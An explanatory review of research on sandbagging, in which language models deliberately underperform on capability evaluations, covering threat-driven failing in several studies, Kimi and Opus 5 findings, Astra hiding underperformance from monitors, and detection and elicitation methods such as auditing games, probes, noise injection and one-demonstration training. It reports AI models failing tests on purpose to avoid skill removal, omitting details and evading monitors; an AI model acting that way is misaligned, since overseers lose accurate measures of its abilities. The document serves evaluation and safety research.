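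*Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) reports a similar test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which were already old by then. Each model had two files, one with the questions and one describing the evaluation. The models opened the description in every trial, so any difference in their scores must come from its contents.

The description had three versions. In the control version, a low score would lead to removal of the skill, which gave the model a reason to do well. In the plain warning, a high score would lead to removal. For the third version, another AI model rewrote the plain warning up to ten times, receiving the drop in accuracy after each attempt, and Chaudhary kept the rewrite that lowered accuracy the most. The cells below give the percentage correct under the control version, the plain warning and the rewritten warning, in that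 order. The programming figures come from 164 problems and the others from 600 questions.

| Task | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.8 → 99.7 → 26.5 | 97.8 → 97.8 → 4.0 | 98.2 → 93.8 → 8.3 |
| School maths problems | 94.7 → 94.5 → 17.5 | 93.2 → 93.8 → 39.8 | 96.0 → 93.7 → 23.2 |
| Science and technology | 80.3 → 80.8 → 57.3 | 81.8 → 78.8 → 68.2 | 73.5 → 72.2 → 33.3 |
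| Programming | 87.2 → 86.6 → 86.6 | 82.9 → 87.8 → 54.9 | 86.6 → 86.0 → 0.0 |

The plain warning had almost no effect. Chaudhary describes it as having none, but Llama's drop of 4.4 points in arithmetic is about four times its standard error and is probably real. A model with a strong preference for keeping its arithmetic ability would still have had reason to fail after the plain warning, yet these three mostly kept answering correctly. This is hard to reconcile with Apollo Research's result, unless Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed from its smaller relative or the details of the two set-ups mattered a great deal.

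The rewritten warnings, by contrast, included invented incident reports, technical-sounding jargon and testimony from other copies of the model that had supposedly lost their skills. One showed a mock status display indicating that scoring above 50% in arithmetic would also destroy the model's language and general reasoning.

### Fear or obedience?

Chaudhary examined 2,419 questions that GPT-4o-mini or Llama answered correctly under the control version and incorrectly under the rewritten warning. In all but three, the model's written reasoning referred to the evaluation or to a plan to underperform. In one case, GPT-4o-mini added 385 and 898, found the correct total of 1,283 among the options, wrote that three right answers would trigger the removal, and chose 1,265. It scored only 4% in arithmetic, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and a model can only score that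 low if it can identify the right answers and avoid them.

It is less clear why the models planned to fail. Chaudhary argues that they were trying to protect themselves and not simply obeying, partly on the ground that the plain warning was also an instruction and had no effect. But the plain warning only states a consequence, while one of the rewritten warnings contains a direct order, "DO NOT SURPASS 10% ACCURACY". The rewriting process favoured whatever lowered the score, so it could easily have produced an order as well as a threat. To separate the two explanations, one would have to give some models only the order and others only the threat.

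Chaudhary also replaced the models' reasoning with the reasoning they had produced under the control version. Of the wrong answers that models gave after openly considering the evaluation, 99.3% became correct. Such a high rate is unsurprising, because the control reasoning usually works out the correct answer and a model that continues from it will naturally give that answer. The test shows that the final answers follow from the written reasoning, but not whether a model wrote that reasoning out of something like self-interest, out of obedience, or to fit a dramatic story about dying machines by playing one that wanted to live.

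Role-play seems to me the hardest of these to rule out.

 

Language models learn from fiction as well as manuals, and the rewritten warnings read a lot like fiction, so a model that hides a skill after reading one may be playing a part. This may not matter much to a tester, because the score misses the skill either way. It does matter for predicting when the model will hide the skill again, since a real notice about a capability threshold would look more like the plain warning.

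### Is programming harder to fail on purpose?

Chaudhary concludes that programming tests are naturally more resistant to underperformance because the model has to produce code that runs. Of the three models in the table, only Claude fits this conclusion, with a programming score that barely moved. GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points in programming, twice what it lost in science and technology, and Llama fell from 87% to zero. Evaluators therefore shouldn't count on programming tests to prevent underperformance.

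The proposed explanation is that models often intend to fail but answer correctly anyway. In one case, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it would introduce a bug by cutting off the last character of a string, then submitted correct code. Chaudhary counted similar cases on 63% of the programming problems the model could solve and 78% of the science questions it could answer. The figure was about 4% in arithmetic, where picking a wrong option takes no effort.

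Those percentages probably overstate how often models intended to underperform but failed. Chaudhary's method counts a question as showing intent if the model's reasoning shows either a strategy or just awareness of being evaluated. The 63% may therefore include many honest answers, because a model that noticed the warning, decided to ignore it and answered honestly could be counted with one that planned a bug and failed to insert it.

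### Whether the model believes the threat

A threat should only influence a model to the extent that the model believes it. Let c be the model's confidence that the warning is true, γ what it would lose if the threat were carried out, and w what it gives up by answering wrongly. If one wrong answer is enough to avoid the threat, failing on purpose pays when

cγ > w, or c > w/γ

If γ is five times w, a model should hold back once it is more than 20% sure that the warning is genuine. An experimenter can get a model to hold back by increasing the threatened loss, as the rewritten warnings did, or by making the warning easier to believe.

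In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) tried to change what Kimi K2.6, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, believed about a test. They first prompted the model to play a role in which it had a goal its developers would disapprove of and had to conceal it. Then they asked it ordinary data-analysis questions. In one condition, they told the model in a note with each question that the task was a proxy for dangerous skills, and that the testers would take good performance as a sign that it could sabotage research.

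Kimi underperformed on 43% of the questions with the note and on none without it. Its reasoning shows why it didn't underperform on the other 57%. In half of all attempts, Kimi doubted the note, often suspecting that the questions had nothing to do with dangerous skills, and in those attempts it almost always answered properly.

| Kimi's view of the note | Share of attempts | Underperformed, among these |
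|---|---|---|
| Doubted it | 50% | 6% |
| Believed it | 42% | 95% |
| Unclear, or missed it | 8% | 0% |

Haroen and colleagues then trained Kimi on invented documents written as though the note were true. Kimi's doubts about the note nearly vanished, and underperformance rose to 96%. Underperformance stayed at zero when the note was absent, so the training had not simply made the model worse at data analysis or generally inclined to fail.

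This is good evidence that belief in the consequences governs the behaviour once a model has something to protect. It is no evidence that Kimi has anything to protect when nobody has written it a part. Here role-play explains the motive by design, and only the response to the note is really a finding. (The sorting into believers and doubters also relies on what Kimi wrote, which may not be what decided its answer.)

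Haroen and colleagues had wanted a model whose motive arose naturally, so they placed 13 open reasoning models in scenes where the model could avoid a threat, such as being shut down or restricted, by misbehaving. None reliably behaved well just because it thought someone was watching. Most either refused to misbehave on grounds of honesty or misbehaved openly while acknowledging that it was a test. The scenes didn't test ability, so the results are only indirect evidence about sandbagging. Still, they suggest that current open models don't tend to make the calculation above unprompted, though models can make it when asked to play a character who would.

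### What developers report about their newest models

Developers have to account for refusals before they look for strategic underperformance. Models learn in training to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal on a weapons question earns no points even if the model knows the answer. Anthropic ran automated weapons tests on a version of Opus 5 without safeguards. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the Astra card, explains that OpenAI counts refusals as successes. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, refuses 15 and gets 25 wrong, its adjusted score is 75. This is a sensible upper limit on ability for a danger test, but it can make a model that refuses more look as if it had learned more. The commentary suggests that this may account for the few large gains in Astra's biology results.

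To check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, Anthropic had a model read 850 transcripts of Opus 5 taking tests of dangerous capabilities in weapons, hacking and AI research. The model rated how suspicious each transcript was on a ten-point scale. Eighteen got a rating above 1, and Anthropic generally saw no sign of sandbagging that would have changed the results. Nobody had told Opus 5 to fail or threatened it with anything beyond what the tests themselves implied, so this check comes closest to testing what a model does by itself.

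In 16 of the 18, Opus 5 found a way to get more points from the scoring program but decided not to use it, because it considered this cheating or beside the point of the task. The points it gave up would not have measured any ability the test was meant to measure, so its lower score did not hide ability as sandbagging would. Taking such points can greatly distort a result. In June 2026, METR, a group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's limit at anywhere from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

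One of the remaining two is harder to dismiss. In a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, Opus 5 thought of some limitations in its answer and possible fixes, judged them out of scope, and decided to "mention nothing about it". Anthropic did not consider this serious. It may have been just an editorial decision, but a model that was cautiously sandbagging would also leave out improvements to its answer on a test of dangerous capabilities.

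If the 850 transcripts were a random sample and the grader would have caught every case, finding none would put the true rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the grader saw only the transcripts, so it could have missed some cases. Anthropic did a similar check on 1,000 transcripts for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary, reports that Anthropic thought a model might sometimes hold back without writing so, but would be unlikely to do it regularly without ever mentioning it. The commentary doubts that this will stay true, and expects it to fail just when it matters most.

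The Opus 5 card contains a reason for doubt. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short phrases, and applied it to an early version of Opus 5 that was auditing expenses. The model found that two rules would count the same receipt twice, and wrote that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. At the same moment, the tool produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care", although neither the task nor the model's visible text had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap. The translations may be inaccurate, and cutting a corner isn't sandbagging. But if the translations are roughly right, a consideration about grading can affect an answer without appearing in the transcript.

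OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection. OpenAI stresses that it had largely told the model to do this, and that Astra is otherwise less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. Again, the model was following instructions, so the tests show that it can hide underperformance, but not that it is inclined to. That ability still makes an audit of transcripts unreliable, because if Astra did have a reason to hold back, reading its reasoning might not reveal it.

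Astra also recognises tests. The news site Transformer reports that it mentioned being evaluated much more often than Sol did, and that Apollo Research, which had early access, concluded that this made its own tests of the model considerably less informative. A model has to recognise a danger test before it can fail it on purpose, and Astra seems able to do that. Kimi, for example, failed on purpose only when it believed the note. But nobody has shown that Astra has a motive to fail. For hacking, the question hardly matters any more, because OpenAI has already put Astra at the Critical level, and finding that it had withheld some skill would not make that result less serious. The question still matters for subjects in which Astra scored low.

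## Can an evaluator tell withheld ability from missing ability?

A low score from Astra could mean that it lacks a skill or that it hid one, and its written reasoning might look the same either way. Clinical psychologists have long faced a similar problem. When someone claims memory loss after an accident and a payment depends on the diagnosis, a poor result on a memory test may come from real memory loss or from faking. Clinicians use symptom validity tests to help decide which it is, and the simplest kind identifies people who score worse than they would by guessing at random.

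### Scoring worse than a guesser

Suppose an examiner shows someone 50 pictures, then presents each one again beside a new picture and asks which of the two she saw before. If she remembers nothing, she has to guess and should get about 25 right. Her chance of getting 17 or fewer is about 1.6%. A score that low suggests she recognized the old pictures and picked the new ones, because nobody can reliably avoid right answers without knowing which they are.

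Honest patients almost never score 17 or fewer. A person with no memory of the pictures at all would score that low in 1.6% of tests, and someone who can still pick the right picture 60% of the time would do so less than once in 5,000 tests.

Unfortunately, most people who are faking don't score this low either. The next table is for someone who remembers every picture but gets some wrong on purpose.

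| Share she gets wrong on purpose | Average score out of 50 | Chance of scoring 17 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 1.6% |
| 60% | 20 | 24% |
| 70% | 15 | 78% |
| 80% | 10 | 99% |

Someone feigning impairment can look badly impaired by missing half of the pictures, which gives the same score as guessing. *Below-Chance Blindness*, in which Cacioli applies the method to language models, reports that scores below chance are rare even among people who are feigning. A below-chance score is strong evidence that the person avoided the correct answers, but a chance-level score of 25 doesn't rule out feigning.

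Clinicians therefore combine several tests and use cut-scores, which are pass marks set well above chance. Suppose each of three tests has a cut-score that 10% of honest patients and 50% of fakers fail to reach. If the clinician suspects only people who fail at least two tests, she still catches half of fakers but wrongly suspects only 2.8% of honest patients. This calculation assumes the tests are independent. The real gain is smaller because some honest patients, such as those with severe dementia, may fail all three.

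### Do models fall below chance?

Cacioli tested three small models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, on 500 questions in each of four subjects under four sets of instructions, for 24,000 trials in total. Each question had ten options, so a guesser would get about 50 of the 500 right, and a model counted as below chance only if it got about 30 or fewer right.

One set of instructions told the models to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell below chance. The lowest result was Llama's 15.6% in law. Here are the ranges across the four subjects, along with the results of another instruction, which asked for the option least likely to be correct:

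| Model | Honest | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30–63% | 27–62% | 2–12% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26–58% | 16–42% | 11–34% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26–63% | 22–60% | 3–8% |

Qwen and Phi mostly did not underperform when told to, but they could avoid right answers when Cacioli gave a more specific instruction. Llama followed the instruction to underperform by favouring the letters E and F, and in physics it scored 33 points higher than usual on questions whose answer was E. A model that picks letters without reading the options should score about 10%, the same as guessing, even when it is following an instruction to fail.

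The wording may also have weakened the test, because a much weaker model would score near 10%, and a model that imitated one perfectly would score no lower. GPT-4o-mini did score far below chance in arithmetic after the rewritten warning, but it could reason in writing before answering, while Cacioli's models had to reply with a single letter.

*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* tests whether Llama chose E and F so often because tempting wrong answers happened to be there. Cacioli rotated the ten options so that every answer moved to a new letter. Llama chose E on 51% of the questions in the original order and 50% after the rotation. When the right answer landed on E, Llama got 72% right, compared with 38% when it was answering honestly. When the right answer landed on A, it got 4% right.

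Cacioli's main preregistered test gave a less clear result. It required Llama to repeat the same letter on more than half of the questions after the rotation, and Llama did so on only 37%. On 20% it chose the letter its earlier answer had moved to, and on the rest it did neither. So Llama's overall preference for E stayed the same, but the questions on which it chose E changed.

An evaluator who sees only the answers could look for a preference for certain answer letters by measuring how evenly a model spreads its choices over them, but I would not rely on this measure yet.

 

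Only Llama showed the pattern clearly, and it did so under an explicit order. Nobody knows how often an honest model would show the same pattern. Phi favoured J in the first study but not in the second. Cacioli also expects the pattern to become a less useful sign as models become more capable.

A more general approach compares two explanations of the whole record. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) builds a mathematical model in which a rational agent does best by underperforming, and derives from it a test for sandbagging that needs only the agent's behaviour. The test is a likelihood ratio, the same quantity that the observer in the fog compared with her criterion.

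In the picture test, 17 right answers are about 11 times as probable from someone who misses 70% on purpose as from a guesser. But an evaluator has to specify the faking strategy to calculate this ratio. If the person misses exactly half on purpose, the ratio is 1 at every score. Cacioli notes that nobody has tried the bandit test on real data.

### Five models and ten methods

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), published by the UK's AI Security Institute in December, describes a contest in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team, acting as evaluators, tried to work out which were underperforming and on which tests. Two models scored below their ability unless the prompt contained a particular trigger. The other three did not underperform, though two of them had odd habits, such as switching languages or piling up double negatives.

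The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it was allowed to train the models. The last two columns give its stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Before training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
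| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two and a half right on average. After the first phase, the team reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two underperformers.

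None of the blue team's ten probabilities lies between 50% and 90%. To win, the team had to put at least 90% on every sandbagger and no more than 50% on every honest model, and Taylor and colleagues think it probably exaggerated to improve its chances. The agents who reported 0.8 to win approval also exaggerated. The 93% for Oak and the 49% for Maple may therefore reflect the rules of the game more than the team's confidence.

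### An honest model that looked guilty

Yew is the clearest example of evaluators mistaking missing ability for withheld ability. It was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that the blue team already had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. Its weak performance reflected its real ability, but the blue team expected a larger model to do better, so it read ordinary failures, such as repeating a command that had already failed, as signs of deception.

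Automated readers made similar mistakes. One AI agent that compared transcripts found Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on a science test suspicious because it was so close to 50%. It also cited nonsensical arithmetic, which an honest but limited model can easily produce.

The researchers studied ten methods in all:

| Method | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Mistakes that seem deliberate | Missed Cedar and raised suspicion of honest models |
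| Changing the prompt | A jump in the score | Honest models improved as well |
| Having the model write the user's part | Text that incriminates the model | No help |
| Deception probes | Internal activity linked to dishonesty | Right about Cedar, with false alarms elsewhere |
| Sandbagging probes | Internal activity linked to ordered underperformance | About as useful as deception probes |
| Sparse autoencoders | Suspicious features in the internal activity | Promising but unproven |
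| Noise injection | A higher score after random changes to the model | Weak and inconsistent |
| Training on the test itself | A large gain from one demonstration | Restored both underperformers, but some honest models also gained |
| Training on a different test | Gains that carry over | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training against refusals | Gains once the model stops refusing | No gain |

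A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The blue team trained its deception probes on the difference between a model pretending to be honest and one pretending to be dishonest, then ran them on the test answers. Cedar's probe scores were clearly high across many tests, which gave the team good evidence against it in the first phase. But Baobab's double negatives also triggered the probes, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on their results.

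Sparse autoencoders split a model's internal activity into many features that people can try to label. On the tests, one of the most active features in the original Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct related to refusing unethical requests, although the model was not sandbagging and refused nothing. A blue team that found this feature in a model it suspected might well have counted it as evidence of sandbagging. The researchers tried sandbagging probes, sparse autoencoders and noise injection only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, so these methods probably look more effective than they would have without that knowledge.

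The blue team did much better in an earlier trial game with simpler models. It caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other, and raised no false alarms. The main game used models built to evade detection, which are harder to catch, so its results may be too pessimistic for a model that has to reason about when to fail and leaves traces of that reasoning.

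The game was also small, with one blue team, and both sandbaggers in the final round came from the same Llama model. Five answers, two of them right, are too few to establish an error rate. The false alarms are more informative than the count because they show what kinds of honest behaviour mislead an evaluator.

### Making the model worse to see it improve

Noise injection tests for withheld ability by making small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Such changes should normally lower the model's scores, but they can raise them if the model has been told or trained to underperform. This is probably because the noise disrupts the underperformance more easily than it damages the underlying skill.

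Taylor and colleagues measured this with the improvement ratio, a model's best accuracy at any noise level divided by its accuracy without noise. In models they had simply told to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2. For Cedar and Oak, it averaged 1.09 on tests where they were sandbagging and 1.04 where they were not. That difference is statistically detectable but far too small to show whether a single model is sandbagging. Because the ratio uses the best of many noisy runs, chance also pushes it above 1, even when a model isn't sandbagging.

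Researchers can be more precise when they have access to a model's internals. Attention heads are the components of a language model that pass information from one part of the text to another. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly these heads varied together when four models answered honestly and when they were told to give wrong answers. The researchers sorted the heads into groups that normally work together. When the models were told to give wrong answers, connections within the groups became sparser in all four, whichever of four grouping methods the researchers used.

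They then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections within their group. This raised accuracy under the sandbagging instructions by more than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did on average. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 percentage points, so the method did little damage to the skill.

This is better evidence than a rise after untargeted noise, because the random heads provide a comparison. But Niyigaba and colleagues could find the right heads only because they had seen each model answer both honestly and dishonestly. An evaluator who suspects a model of underperforming doesn't know which of its answers are honest. She could instruct it to underperform and look for the heads involved, but she would have to assume that it uses the same heads when it underperforms without being instructed to.

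### What one demonstration can do

The most effective method in the auditing game, and one of the simplest, was to train the model to produce a worked solution to one of the test questions and then test it again. This is a form of elicitation, meaning any effort to bring out a system's full ability. Training on just one solution restored Cedar's performance across the tests on which it had held back. The method would have exposed Oak too, but the blue team ran out of time before it could train any model on the hacking puzzles.

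One solved equation can't teach anyone algebra, so if a model trained on a single demonstration then solves many problems unlike it, the model must already have had most of what it needed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid skills behind a password, as van der Weij and colleagues did, by training models to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing. Such a model already has the skill, along with a habit that controls when it uses that skill, so further training only has to change the habit.

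On tasks that require a long answer, such as programming and mathematics, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. A single letter gives the model much less information than a full solution about the kind of work the trainer wants, and it is easy to memorize.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, often even when each area had its own password. But demonstrations from other tests did not improve Oak's hacking score. So an evaluator who trains a model on harmless programming tasks can't assume that the training also brings out a skill the model hides only on dangerous ones.

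The quality of the demonstrations also matters. When Greenblatt and colleagues used solutions from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often well below their real ability. Adding more of these solutions didn't close the gap. This is a serious limit when testing for dangerous skills, because an evaluator may have no expert solutions, or the model may be better than any expert she can find.

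### Was the skill there before?

Training can bring out an ability a model was withholding, but it can also teach a new one. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs a definition of ability that doesn't include everything a model could be taught. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying it. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable under this definition, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

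In the auditing game, the trigger showed how much Oak was hiding. It raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by 13 percentage points, but one demonstration raised it by about 36. Nearly two thirds of the gain from the demonstration was therefore not ability that Oak had been hiding behind its trigger. Some of that may have been new learning, and some may have been skill that Oak didn't normally use even with the trigger. An evaluator who knew only about the 36-point gain would have greatly overestimated how much Oak was withholding.

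Tic-tac-toe is a more extreme case. The models played against a program that always responded the same way, so a model could copy the moves in the demonstration and get the same result every time. Most models improved to nearly 100%, whether or not they had been withholding ability.

Honest models also improved on ordinary tests, though by less. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test after one demonstration, and the blue team continued to believe it was sandbagging on that test. The trusted reference model also gained 10 points on a set of reasoning questions. The blue team kept the version of each model from the training stage with the largest gain, which tends to exaggerate every model's improvement.

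The evaluator can allow for this by giving the same training to a model she trusts. If the trusted model gains 10 points and the suspected model gains 40, ordinary learning is a poor explanation for the difference. She could conclude almost nothing from a gain of 12. But the comparison works only if the two models would otherwise learn at similar rates, and the more capable one may learn more from a good example.

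Removing underperformance is easier than detecting it, because an evaluator can train every model and use the later score without deciding which ones were hiding ability. To detect underperformance, she has to explain where the improvement came from. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, because a model that hides one skill may be deceptive in other ways. It also points out that outside evaluators often lack the access they need to train a model or read its internal activity.

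### When nobody can show the right answer

If an evaluator has no good demonstrations but can recognize a right answer, she can try reinforcement learning. As in Redwood Research's Linux example, however, reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already does. In one of the methods that Greenblatt and colleagues used, a model attempted 640 problems, and they trained it on the 64 best attempts before repeating the process. A model that gets 20% right produces 128 correct answers, enough to fill the training set, but one that gets 1% right produces only about six, so the other roughly 58 attempts it trains on are wrong.

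Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, where the locked models still got some answers right, but it did much worse in mathematics when the models were imitating a model that could hardly solve anything.

Ryd and colleagues at the MATS research programme, Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic tested what happens when the evaluator is also weaker than the model. The figures here come from The Decoder's news report *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*. The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to give plausible but wrong answers to olympiad mathematics, science and programming questions. They then tried to recover its ability using either help from two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1-8B, or ten answers they knew to be correct.

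| Training | Source of the answers or rewards | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | GPT-4o-mini | 85–94% |
| Supervised | Llama 3.1-8B | 40% in mathematics |
| Supervised | Ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning | A weaker model or ten verified answers | Little or nothing in almost all runs |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | A weaker model, even Llama 3.1-8B | 88–99% |

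Supervised training means training a model to reproduce given answers, as in the one-demonstration experiments. It worked surprisingly well even with imperfect answers from GPT-4o-mini. The explanation that Greenblatt and colleagues suggest for a similar result probably applies here too. A weaker model's mistakes may be hard for a strong model to copy exactly, so the strong model still partly uses its own knowledge.

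Reinforcement learning alone failed for two reasons. When a weaker model gave the rewards, gpt-oss-120b learned to write wrong answers that sounded convincing, so its rewards rose but its accuracy didn't. With the ten verified answers, the rewards were reliable, but the model rarely produced a right answer. Supervised training first got it to attempt the questions properly, and reinforcement learning could then improve on those attempts.

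These are the most encouraging results for evaluators so far, partly because the model was much larger than those Greenblatt and colleagues used. But the researchers had trained it to sandbag, and The Decoder notes that a habit learned this way may be shallower than one a model developed by itself. The tasks were also short, and each had a single answer to check. In a long research project, a model could do slightly worse at many points, and the evaluator might have no correct version to compare the work with.

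The method also depends on the model behaving the same way after training as during it. Ryd and colleagues tested a version of the model that could tell whether it was still in training. With Llama 3.1-8B as the supervisor, the combined training then recovered only 36% of the model's performance in mathematics, down from 88%, and 60% in science, down from 99%. In some runs, reinforcement learning partly undid the gains from supervised training, because the model learned to answer correctly in training while still underperforming afterwards. An evaluator would therefore have to make the situations during and after training look identical to the model, which gets harder as models such as Astra become better at recognizing tests.
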